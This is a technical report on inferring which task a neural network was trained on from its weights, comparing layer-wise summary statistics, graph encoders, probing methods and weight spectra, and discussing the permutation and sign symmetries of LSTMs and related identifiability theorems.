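# Identifying a neural network's task from its weights, and why summary statistics are not enough

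## The question and the argument behind it

Task identification means working out which task a neural network was trained on, given its weights and architecture but not its training data. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a network can have anywhere from a few thousand to many billions of them. Task identification is part of weight space learning, a branch of machine learning in which the data are themselves trained networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, which describe the learners of data, from ordinary inputs, which describe data. This report examines the claim by Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, that identifying a network's task requires understanding what the network computes, and that summary statistics of the weights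 cannot provide that understanding.

Identifying a network's task from its weights is useful because many trained networks are in circulation and little is known about most of them. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the largest public repository, reported more than two million public models. Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025), in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, examined 1.2 million of them and found that over 30% had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Another 28.9% had a card that was empty or held only an automatic template. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models, but their quality was very uneven. In a manual check, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that nearly 68% of models came with no information about their training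 data. An auditor who wants to know what a poorly documented model does, or whether it inherited a bias from its data, often has little besides the weights. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, therefore call for methods that infer a model's function, performance and ancestry from the weights themselves.

### Weights, training and recurrent networks

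A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the value passing along it. A neuron adds up what arrives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In the notation of Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, the value of neuron $j$ is

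$$v_j = l_j\left(\sum_{j'} w_{jj'}\, v_{j'}\right),$$

where $w_{jj'}$ is the weight on the connection to $j$ from $j'$ and $l_j$ is the nonlinear function. The architecture settles which neurons there are and how they connect. Once the weights are fixed as well, the output for every possible input follows.

Training is the search for useful weights. They usually start at random values. The training program feeds in examples and measures, with a loss function, how far the outputs lie from the desired ones. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

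$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w F.$$

Here $F$ is the loss on the current examples, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step thousands of times or more. It is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights, and two runs from different random starts generally end with different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of one network's weights at one moment in training.

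The networks in the 2024 paper are recurrent, which means that they process a sequence one element at a time and carry a hidden state, a vector of numbers, from each step to the next. In the simplest design the hidden state at step $t$ is

$$h^{(t)} = \sigma\left(W^{hx} x^{(t)} + W^{hh} h^{(t-1)} + b\right).$$

The matrix $W^{hx}$ is applied to the current element and $W^{hh}$ to the previous state, $b$ is a vector of constants called biases, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The same matrices are used at every step, so an early element can affect the output much later. Herrmann and colleagues describe the weight matrix of such a network as its program. The comparison has some mathematical basis, since an idealised recurrent network can simulate any computer, although one of finite size and precision cannot.

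Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the influence of an early input on a late error shrinks or grows exponentially with the distance between them. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, gets round this with an additional internal state $s$. (*Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026), a recent tutorial, calls it the cell state.) In the version now standard, the updates are

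$$s^{(t)} = g^{(t)} \odot i^{(t)} + s^{(t-1)} \odot f^{(t)}, \qquad h^{(t)} = \phi\left(s^{(t)}\right) \odot o^{(t)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element and $\phi$ is another nonlinear function. The vector $g$ holds candidate new content. The gates $i$, $f$ and $o$ take values between 0 and 1, and they set how much of that content enters, how much of the old state stays and how much of the result reaches the hidden state. Lipton and colleagues explain the odd name by the timescales involved. Weights change slowly during training and serve as a long-term memory, activations vanish after a moment, and the internal state lies in between.

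Each of $g$, $i$, $f$ and $o$ has its own weight matrices and biases, so even a small LSTM has many parameters. The LSTMs in the 2024 paper are tiny by current standards, with two layers of 32 hidden neurons, but the connections among those neurons alone have 12,288 weights.

### Model zoos and encoders

To learn anything general about weights, researchers need many networks whose history they know. A model zoo is a collection of trained networks, each with a record of its task, its training settings and usually its accuracy. The zoos that Han and colleagues list range from a handful of image transformers to more than 3.8 million sets of weights from small image classifiers. Herrmann and colleagues built two zoos, one for formal languages and one for rotated handwritten digits, each with 1,000 LSTMs and nine checkpoints per network.

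The variation among a zoo's networks limits what anyone can learn from it. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) objects that the networks in an earlier zoo of image classifiers differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Differences in any property predicted from their weights then come from seed noise and reflect little real difference in function. Building a zoo also takes a great deal of computing power. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) avoids this by training weight space models on miscellaneous networks downloaded from Hugging Face, and reports that they often outperformed those trained on laboratory zoos.

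An encoder is a network that takes all of another network's weights, $\theta$, and returns a short vector $z = E(\theta)$, called that network's representation. A small second network then predicts some property $y = g(z)$ of the original network, such as its accuracy, how long it was trained, or its task. In the 2024 paper, $z$ has only 16 entries. Representations can also be used to search a repository for networks similar to a given one, since similar networks should have nearby vectors.

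### What "task" can mean

The word "task" can mean three things that usually go together: the dataset of examples the network was trained on, the function from inputs to outputs that it came to compute, or one parameter within a family of tasks whose general form is already known. In the formal-language zoo, every string is a run of *a*'s followed by runs of *b*'s, *c*'s and *d*'s, and three whole numbers determine the language by fixing how much longer or shorter each later run is than the first. In the digit zoo, the parameter is the angle by which all the images are rotated.

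The dataset a network was trained on doesn't necessarily reveal what function the network computes now. For example, if every dog in a collection of photographs stood on grass, a network trained on those photographs to separate dogs from cats might instead compute whether there is grass in the picture. The 2024 zoos contain a starker example, because Herrmann and colleagues saved the first of a run's nine checkpoints at step 0, before any training. That checkpoint has the same task label as the later ones. The label correctly records the data that the run went on to use, but it doesn't describe what the network computes at step 0, because the weights are still random.

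Recovering a parameter is also a much narrower problem than describing an unknown function. The formal-language family has 216 languages, and a predictor trained on the zoo only has to output three small numbers. Someone who downloads an undocumented model has no such list of possible answers. In the 2024 paper, the labels record the dataset and the predictor outputs a parameter, but the claim about understanding concerns the function.

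### What "weights alone" allows

A person with a network's weights can read them as arrays of numbers without running the network. Herrmann and colleagues call an encoder that works this way mechanistic. The person can also run the network on chosen inputs, known as probes, and record the outputs. The paper calls an encoder functionalist if it relies on these outputs and has no direct access to the weights. Han and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, using the terms "model-based" and "model-free". Someone who also had the true data, meaning the original examples and their correct answers, could measure the network's performance directly, and the examples themselves would largely reveal the task.

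Identifying a network's task from "weights alone" rules out only the use of the true data. It allows running the network as well as reading its weights, because anyone with the weights and the architecture can compute the outputs. Kahana and colleagues use the phrase in this broad sense. Their search method, ProbeLog, feeds the same few thousand everyday photographs to every classifier in a collection and records how strongly each output responds, without using training data or documentation. When they searched 1,500 classifiers for a concept by name, the best match was correct 43.8% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

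A functionalist encoder, which runs the network, cannot distinguish two networks that compute exactly the same function by different methods, however much their weights differ. A mechanistic encoder, which reads the weights, has access to those differences, along with many others that don't affect the output.

### The argument in four steps

Herrmann and colleagues tested their encoders on several properties, among them accuracy and the stage that training had reached. They laid particular stress on the task, because predicting it "demands a genuine understanding of the RNN's function" (RNN stands for recurrent neural network), and they held that such understanding goes beyond high-level statistics of the weights. The remark is there to justify a choice of test, and the paper has no separate defence of it. Taken together with the paper's comments on the various encoders, though, it amounts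 to an argument:

1. Networks with different functions can share the same summary statistics.
2. So whatever identifies the task must use how the weights are arranged.
3. Arrangement matters because it fixes the function.
4. So success at task identification shows that a representation captures function.

The layer-wise statistics are the mean, the standard deviation and five quantiles (the minimum, the three quartiles and the maximum) of each weight matrix. They reduce the more than twelve thousand weights in the two LSTM layers to 168 numbers. Networks that compute different functions can have identical statistics. For example, a single output neuron with two inputs and the weights 1 and −1 has a positive sum when the first input is larger. Swapping the weights makes the sum positive when the second input is larger, but leaves the mean, the standard deviation and every quantile unchanged.

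The second step is that if both networks have the same statistics, anything that distinguishes them must lie in what the statistics discard, which is how the weights are assigned to connections. Functionalist encoders also use this arrangement, because running a network applies each weight on its own connection. The third step is that the arrangement should be informative because, for a given architecture, the arranged weights determine the output for every input. Some rearrangements, such as consistently renumbering the hidden neurons, don't change the function.

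The fourth step makes task identification a measure of how good a representation is. Herrmann and colleagues write that if the networks used to train an encoder differ only superficially, its representations will reflect only those superficial properties, so the family of tasks has to be complex enough to make the representations capture deeper ones. Their condition concerns the training of encoders, but a test of task identification seems to need it just as much.

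Let $s(\theta)$ be the summary statistics of a network with weights $\theta$. The first step of the argument requires only that two possible weight settings, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, have $s(\theta) = s(\theta')$ but compute different functions. The neuron before and after its weights are exchanged is one such pair. The second step requires that networks actually trained on different tasks have statistics too similar to tell apart.

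The trained networks in the zoo occupy a very small part of the space of possible weights, and training may well push networks for different tasks towards different parts of it. If training on one language reliably produced larger recurrent weights than training on another, the standard deviation of a single matrix would separate the two groups, and an encoder could identify the language without any information about how the weights are arranged. Other weight settings with the same standard deviation and a different function would still exist, but none of them would be in the zoo. How much the statistics of trained networks overlap between tasks depends on the tasks, the architecture and the training recipe, and the only way to find out is to train the networks and measure the overlap.

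## What summary statistics of the weights keep and what they lose

The layer-wise statistics consist of seven numbers for each weight matrix and each bias vector. For an array with entries $w_1, \dots, w_n$, two of them are the mean and the standard deviation,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-\mu)^2},$$

and the other five are the minimum, the three quartiles and the maximum. All seven depend only on which values occur in the array and how often. Where each value sits makes no difference.

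The 168 summary statistics for a two-layer LSTM come from twelve arrays per layer. The candidate content and the three gates each have a matrix of input weights, a matrix of recurrent weights and a vector of biases. A network in the formal-language zoo of Herrmann and colleagues has 13,766 parameters: 12,288 weights among its hidden neurons, 768 weights on the connections from the six input symbols, 512 biases and 198 parameters in the output layer. Each statistic therefore corresponds to about 82 parameters on average.

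The experiments may have used an even coarser summary than the text describes. The paper reports that the encoder for these statistics has 1,248,016 parameters, which fits an input of only 70 numbers, or seven for each of ten arrays. There would be ten arrays if the software stores the four parts of an LSTM layer as one block and the output layer is included, so the code may have pooled the four parts that the text describes as separate.

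This crude summary has two practical advantages. Renumbering the hidden neurons only moves entries within each array, so the statistics stay the same and the encoder doesn't have to learn that the renumbered network is equivalent. The number of statistics also stays fixed as the layers get wider. The drawback is that the statistics also stay the same under rearrangements that change the function, as in the earlier example of the neuron with weights 1 and −1.

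### One set of statistics, four functions

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to work this out in full. Let

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(w_{21}x_1 + w_{22}x_2),$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the inputs are bits. Each row of the weight matrix belongs to one hidden neuron. With the rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the output is $|x_1 - x_2|$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. With the rows $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the second neuron never produces anything and the output is the sum $x_1 + x_2$.

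| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ | Rows $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Both matrices contain 1 twice and −1 twice, so both have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and quantiles −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. A predictor that receives only these seven numbers must give the same answer for both networks, however powerful it is and however many examples it was trained on.

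There are six ways to place two 1s and two −1s in the matrix. Two of them give XOR and two give the sum, because swapping the rows in either case only renumbers the hidden neurons. The remaining two have identical rows. If both rows are $(1,-1)$, the output is $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, and if both are $(-1,1)$, it is $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$. So the six matrices compute four different functions but have the same statistics.

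As a network grows, the number of weight orders that preserve the statistics increases much faster than the number sure to preserve the function. A recurrent matrix for 32 hidden neurons has 1,024 entries. If they all differ, they can be arranged in $1024!$ orders, roughly $10^{2640}$, all with the same seven statistics. Renumbering the neurons gives only $32!$ orders, about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$, that are sure to preserve the function. Some of the other orders might give nearly the same function, but only by coincidence.

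Herrmann and colleagues checked the effect on their own networks by renumbering the neurons in only some of an LSTM's matrices. This changes the LSTM's output, but it didn't change the representation that the encoder computed from the layer-wise statistics.

These rearrangements are artificial, and training might never produce them. But in *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) found similar summaries for two trained networks that performed very differently. They summarised 13,000 image classifiers more finely, by cutting each network's list of weights into 32 consecutive stretches and recording a 32-bin histogram for each. The two networks, both trained on handwritten digits, were close together in the resulting map, although one classified 99.0% of test images correctly and the other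 19.6%.

### Why the statistics predict accuracy

Pairs like that must be uncommon, because weight statistics predict accuracy very well in large collections of networks. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, by Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), is the best-known demonstration, and Herrmann and colleagues took their layer-wise statistics from it. Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, which classify an image by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. They trained about 30,000 on each of four datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and house numbers. All the networks had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights, but each had a different, randomly drawn combination of training settings, such as the learning rate and the spread of the initial weights. Near-duplicates shared between the training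 and test networks would have made accuracy look easier to predict than it was.

Each network has four layers. With seven numbers for the weights of a layer and seven for its biases, that makes 56 features (they used the variance in place of the standard deviation). An ensemble of decision trees then learned to predict test accuracy from the features. The score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the predictor}}{\text{mean squared error of the best constant guess}},$$

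which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Input to the predictor | Digits | Clothing | Objects | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layer-wise statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Seven statistics of all weights pooled | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| All 4,970 weights in order | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Training settings | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

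Predictors given the 56 statistics did slightly better than those given the complete weights. The statistics are computed from the weights and contain no additional information, so they must be easier to learn from. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that computing quantiles requires sorting, which their predictors probably couldn't learn to do, and that a predictor with fewer inputs needs fewer examples.

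They also tested whether a predictor trained on one collection works on another. Average accuracy differs between datasets, so they looked at ranking, which they measured with Kendall's tau. To compute it, one takes every pair of networks and checks whether the predicted order matches the true order. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

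A perfect ranking has τ = 1 and a random one has τ near 0. In transfer between datasets, τ ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, so 80% to 90% of pairs were in the right order. Transfer to a different architecture was weaker. A predictor trained on the small networks, using only the 14 statistics of the final layer, ranked much larger networks of three widths with τ of 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. These rankings are better than chance, but a τ of 0.28 means that more than a third of pairs are in the wrong order.

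The size and spread of a network's weights carry information about its accuracy because training moves the weights away from their starting values. The biases in these networks all started at zero, so the gap between the largest and the smallest bias measures how far training pushed them apart. Unterthiner and colleagues noticed that this gap, in the first and last layers, often rose and fell with accuracy. Among the object classifiers trained with two of the three optimisers, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in a group of networks that performed near chance and above 0.1 in all the others.

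The training settings add to the effect. The penalty on large weights varied by a factor of a million and the variance of the initial weights by a factor of 500, and many networks did no better than random guessing. A strong penalty shrinks the weights, while a large initial variance leaves them widely spread. Settings that spoil a training run can therefore show up in the statistics, whatever the task. But the statistics predicted accuracy better than the settings did, so they also contain other information.

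Unterthiner and colleagues also gave scrambled networks to a predictor trained on all the weights in their original order. When they shuffled the weights within each of the three convolutional layers, keeping weights and biases separate, the predicted accuracy changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. Shuffling the final layer changed it by 5.9 points. Scrambling the filters would ruin almost any working classifier, yet the predictor still forecast nearly the accuracy of the original network. It made little use of the filters' arrangement, although that information was available. Its predictions were closer to a measure of how well the training run had gone than of how the altered network would perform.

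The networks were also very small, and the best object classifier reached only 56% accuracy. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* argues that collections like this one are far from the models people deploy. Researchers still build on the approach. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) extends it to networks still in training, predicting their final accuracy from their current weights. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) used simple weight statistics as predictors on its own collection and concluded that high fidelity will require more advanced predictors.

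### Recognising what a network encodes

The statistics do much worse on questions about content. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group behind ProbeLog, compared the same kind of statistics with other methods on four benchmarks. In two of them, the task is to rank image classifiers by accuracy. One uses the collection of object classifiers from Unterthiner and colleagues, and the other, CIFAR10 Wild Park, contains networks with three to five layers.

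The other two benchmarks consist of implicit neural representations, which are networks that each store a single picture in their weights. Each network is trained to take the two coordinates of a position in its picture and output the brightness there. The pictures show handwritten digits in one benchmark and clothing in the other, with ten classes each, and the goal is to identify the stored picture's class. This is close to task identification, because the picture is both the network's training data and the function it computes.

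| Method | Digit class (correct) | Clothing class (correct) | Accuracy ranking, object classifiers (τ) | Accuracy ranking, Wild Park (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise statistics | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Graph encoder, no probes | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Directly learned probes (128) | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen (128 probes) | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

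Accuracy and τ are on different scales, so the fair comparison is between methods within each column. When ranking the object classifiers, the statistics put about 96% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 98% for the best method. The gap was much larger for naming the digit, where accuracy was 40% with the statistics and 98% with the best method. Since 40% is still four times the rate of random guessing, the statistics must carry some information about the picture. This may be because a more detailed picture needs larger weights, but Kahana and colleagues didn't investigate why.

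The graph encoder treats neurons as the nodes of a graph and weights as the links between them. The version without probes never runs the network, yet it identified 92.3% of the digits. An encoder that keeps the arrangement of the weights can therefore close most of the gap between the statistics and the best method without access to outputs, so much of that gap comes from discarding the arrangement.

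The loss of the weights' arrangement may only partly explain why summary statistics are not enough. Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) observe in *WeightCLIP* that weights contain information about the training data, but that it competes with the effects of optimisation noise, training settings and weight symmetries. Renumbering neurons does not change layer-wise statistics, but noise and settings do, and their influence is hard to separate from that of the data using only a few numbers.

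#### How the probes work

In the simplest method, Kahana and colleagues run every network on the same set of inputs, called probes, join each network's outputs into one vector, and train a classifier to predict the network's label from it. Gradient descent adjusts the probes along with the classifier. A probe is a position for an implicit neural representation and an image for an image classifier.

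Training the probes helped little. Kahana and colleagues got results about as good, and sometimes better, with random synthetic inputs that they never trained. With 64 probes on the clothing pictures, accuracy was 83.2% for randomly chosen positions and 78.4% for learned ones. With 128 probes, it was 85.6% and 80.8%. For the image classifiers, the random probes were computer-generated pictures that look nothing like photographs. The learned images resembled low-level noise, and Kahana and colleagues suspected that these images fitted peculiarities of the networks used for training.

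ProbeGen computes each probe from a short code, $p_i = G(z_i)$, using a generator $G$ shared by all the probes. The generator is a stack of linear layers with no nonlinearities between them. The stack can't express anything a single linear layer couldn't, but it changes which solutions training tends to find, and here it reduced overfitting. For images, the layers are convolutional, which gives the probes some local structure. On the clothing pictures with 128 probes, ProbeGen does modestly better than random positions, at 87.7% against 85.6%.

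Random probes work well on networks that store pictures because each probe returns the brightness at one point. Together the outputs are a sample of the picture, so identifying it becomes ordinary image recognition. A person shown the outputs of ProbeGen's probes at their positions can easily identify many of the digits, even though the probes cover less than 20% of the pixels. The benchmark is good evidence that layer-wise statistics discard content, but few networks reveal their content so directly, so it probably overstates how easily probing would recover the task of an unfamiliar model.

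Kahana and colleagues also found that a coarse summary of a network's outputs can predict its accuracy well. The entropy of an output measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. On Wild Park, a predictor that received only the entropy of each output reached τ = 0.877, compared with 0.932 for ProbeGen and 0.719 for the weight statistics. More accurate networks tended to concentrate their probability on fewer classes. A predictor can use this pattern without information about which class the network predicted, just as the trees of Unterthiner and colleagues could use the size of the biases.

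### How high-level is a statistic?

The statistics discussed so far depend only on the values in each array, not on their positions. Kahana and colleagues object to them because they leave out the relations between neurons. Other statistics do measure such relations, and the most studied of these come from the spectrum of a weight matrix.

The spectrum of a matrix $W$ is the set of eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. Their square roots, the singular values, are the factors by which $W$ stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. If the entries of a large matrix are independent Gaussian noise, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution and stay within a limited band. In well-trained networks the spectrum often has a heavy tail instead, meaning that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats this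 as a sign of strong correlations among the weights.

Unlike layer-wise statistics, the spectrum of a weight matrix changes when the matrix's entries are shuffled, because shuffling destroys the correlations between them. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) and *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) use this shuffle to test unusually large eigenvalues. Those that remain afterward can't come from learned correlations. In these experiments the remaining eigenvalues accompanied a late collapse in test accuracy, but their source is less clear. The first paper traces them to a handful of abnormally large weights, but in the second, setting the largest weights to zero or replacing them with random values did not substantially reduce the number of such eigenvalues.

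Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived a formula that contains both kinds of information. For the final-layer weights $W$ of a network with $m$ outputs, it is

$$\mathcal{F}(W) = \frac{\lambda}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top W) - \frac{1}{2m}\log\det(W^\top W) + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{2\pi}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that sets the expected scale of the weights. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top W)$ is the sum of the squared entries. For a matrix with $n$ entries it equals $n(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, so anyone with the layer-wise statistics can compute it. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and it depends on how the entries are arranged. If one chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the formula, what remains, apart from a constant, is half the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and the geometric mean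 of the eigenvalues. That ratio measures how uneven they are.

Wilson and colleagues found that the formula predicts the quality of large image classifiers and language models well without any data. But their derivation drops terms that cancel only when the networks being compared were trained on the same dataset. The formula compares networks on one task and was not designed to distinguish tasks.

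A spectrum also loses information, because rotating the inputs or outputs of a matrix leaves every singular value unchanged but generally changes the function. In the small example above, all six matrices have the singular values 2 and 0, so the spectrum cannot distinguish them. Relations between particular rows and columns distinguish the functions better. For each of the four functions, the table lists the dot product of the two rows (the sum of the products of matching entries), the dot product of the two columns, and the sum of each column.

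| Function | Singular values | Row product | Column product | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2, 0 | −2 | −2 | 0, 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2, 0 | −2 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 2, 0 | 2 | −2 | 2, −2 |
| $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ | 2, 0 | 2 | −2 | −2, 2 |

The column product separates the sum from XOR, which neither the seven statistics nor the spectrum can do. The row product separates those two from the other two functions, which have identical rows, and the column sums separate the remaining two from each other. Together, these simple statistics identify all four functions.

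For larger matrices, such products can preserve almost all the information in the matrix. If the singular values of a 32 by 32 matrix are distinct and nonzero, the dot products of all pairs of rows and all pairs of columns, including each row and column with itself, determine the matrix up to 32 choices of sign. That leaves $2^{32}$ candidates, about four billion, compared with at least $1024!$ for the layer-wise statistics. But there are 1,056 of these products, more than the 1,024 entries in the matrix. They also depend on how the neurons are numbered, a problem that layer-wise statistics avoid.

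In mathematics, a statistic is any quantity computed from data, so even the full list of weights is one. The remark by Herrmann and colleagues that task prediction goes beyond "high-level statistical analysis" is therefore only as precise as the word "high-level". It clearly applies to the seven numbers per array that they tested, which do not distinguish XOR from addition. It applies less as a summary keeps more of the relations between neurons, and no natural boundary separates statistical summaries from those that capture the function.

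## Which differences between weights change the function

Layer-wise statistics fail to distinguish some networks that compute different functions. An encoder that receives every weight in order can instead give different descriptions to networks that compute the same function, and it then has to learn the same thing separately for each version of a network. An ideal encoder would ignore weight changes that don't affect the function and detect all the others.

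### Renumbering the neurons of an LSTM

The order of the hidden neurons in a layer is arbitrary, but each neuron has weights in many matrices, and these have to move together. Suppose neurons 5 and 9 in the first layer of an LSTM trade places. By the rules that Herrmann and colleagues list, the function stays the same only if all of the following happen:

- Rows 5 and 9 swap in the four matrices of input weights (one for the candidate content and one for each gate), because row 5 computes the values for neuron 5.
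- Rows 5 and 9 also swap in the four recurrent matrices, as do entries 5 and 9 in every bias vector.
- Columns 5 and 9 swap in the four recurrent matrices, because column 5 multiplies the previous output of neuron 5.
- Columns 5 and 9 swap in the four input matrices of the second layer, which read the first layer's hidden state. For neurons in the second layer, the columns of the output layer swap instead.

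A few lines of algebra confirm this for any renumbering. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and reorders a vector. For each $q$ among $g$, $i$, $f$ and $o$, replace the weights by

$$\tilde W_q^{hx} = P\,W_q^{hx}, \qquad \tilde W_q^{hh} = P\,W_q^{hh}P^\top, \qquad \tilde b_q = P\,b_q.$$

If the previous hidden state is the old one reordered, $P h^{(t-1)}$, then

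$$\tilde W_q^{hx} x^{(t)} + \tilde W_q^{hh} P h^{(t-1)} + \tilde b_q = P\left(W_q^{hx} x^{(t)} + W_q^{hh} h^{(t-1)} + b_q\right),$$

because $P^\top P$ is the identity. The remaining operations treat each neuron separately, so the new internal state and hidden state are also the old ones reordered. The hidden state starts at zero, which reordering doesn't change, so the argument holds at every step. The next layer replaces its matrix $V$ by $VP^\top$ and receives the same values as before.

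The gates and the candidate content must all use the same permutation $P$, because the LSTM multiplies them neuron by neuron. If only the input gate's weights moved, neuron 9's gate could end up controlling what enters neuron 5. In a formal-language network, each first-layer neuron has 412 parameters that must move with it. The neurons in each of the two layers can be ordered in $32!$ ways, so every network in the zoo has about $7 \times 10^{70}$ versions that differ only in how the neurons are numbered.

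### Sign flips, scaling and spare parameters

In some networks, reversing the signs of certain weights also leaves the function unchanged. For example, the common nonlinear function tanh (hyperbolic tangent) satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Reversing the sign of every weight into a tanh neuron, including its bias, therefore reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the sign of every weight out of it cancels the effect. The sigmoid, which gives values between 0 and 1, is symmetric around 0.5 instead of 0, so the same sign changes shift the next layer's inputs by a constant. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out that changing a later bias can cancel this shift.

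An LSTM uses tanh for its content and sigmoids for its gates, so a sign flip has to treat the two differently. To flip neuron 5, one reverses the signs of row 5 in the weights and biases that produce the candidate content, but not in those of the gates. One also reverses the signs of column 5 in all four recurrent matrices and in the next layer. The neuron's internal state and output change sign, and every other value stays the same. Each of the 64 hidden neurons can be flipped independently, which raises the number of equivalent versions to about $10^{90}$.

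Layer-wise statistics can also differ between two networks that compute the same function. A sign flip that preserves the function reverses the signs of a row of weights, which generally changes the matrix's mean and quantiles.

Networks with relu neurons also have a continuous symmetry. For any positive $\lambda$, $\mathrm{relu}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$, so multiplying all the weights into a neuron by $\lambda$ and dividing all the weights out of it by $\lambda$ leaves the network's function unchanged. With $\lambda = 100$, each of these weights changes by a factor of 100, but the network still computes the same function. LSTMs lack this symmetry because neither tanh nor the sigmoid scales in this way.

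The LSTMs in the 2024 zoos have other redundancies because of how the software stores them. Every gate of every neuron has two biases, one stored with the input weights and one with the recurrent weights. Only their sum matters, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the function. Han and colleagues describe a similar redundancy in networks that output probabilities through the softmax function, where adding the same constant to all the raw outputs doesn't change the probabilities.

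### How nearly the function fixes the weights

Mathematicians asked in the early 1990s whether any other changes preserve the function. For most networks of several simple kinds, the answer is no. Sussmann proved the first such theorem in 1992, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates it for a single input:

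$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

If no smaller network of this kind computes the same function, any other network with $h$ hidden neurons that computes it differs only by reordering and sign flips.

Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved a similar result for recurrent networks that run in continuous time. They explain the idea with a single neuron. Suppose $c\tanh(bu)$ and $c'\tanh(b'u)$ are equal for every input $u$. Since $\tanh(z) = z - z^3/3 + \dots$, matching the first and third powers of $u$ gives

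$$cb = c'b', \qquad cb^3 = c'b'^3.$$

If $cb$ isn't zero, dividing the second equation by the first gives $b^2 = b'^2$, so either both weights are unchanged or both have changed sign. The nonlinearity makes the individual weights recoverable up to that sign change. Without the cubic term, as in a linear network, only the product $cb$ would be fixed, and $b$ could be any nonzero number.

In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag extended the result to networks that run in steps, including the simple recurrent design described earlier, though without biases. With $n$ hidden neurons, exactly $2^n n!$ sign flips and reorderings are available. The theorem has four conditions on the weights:

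- every neuron receives some input directly;
- no two neurons have equal or opposite input weights;
- every neuron has a connection to the output;
- the inputs can influence the whole hidden state (a requirement from control theory called controllability).

These conditions hold for generic weights, meaning that the exceptions satisfy particular polynomial equations and have probability zero if the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. The theorem also assumes that the hidden state starts at zero. Albertini and Sontag's *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* drops that assumption but requires that some input sequence can distinguish any two starting states.

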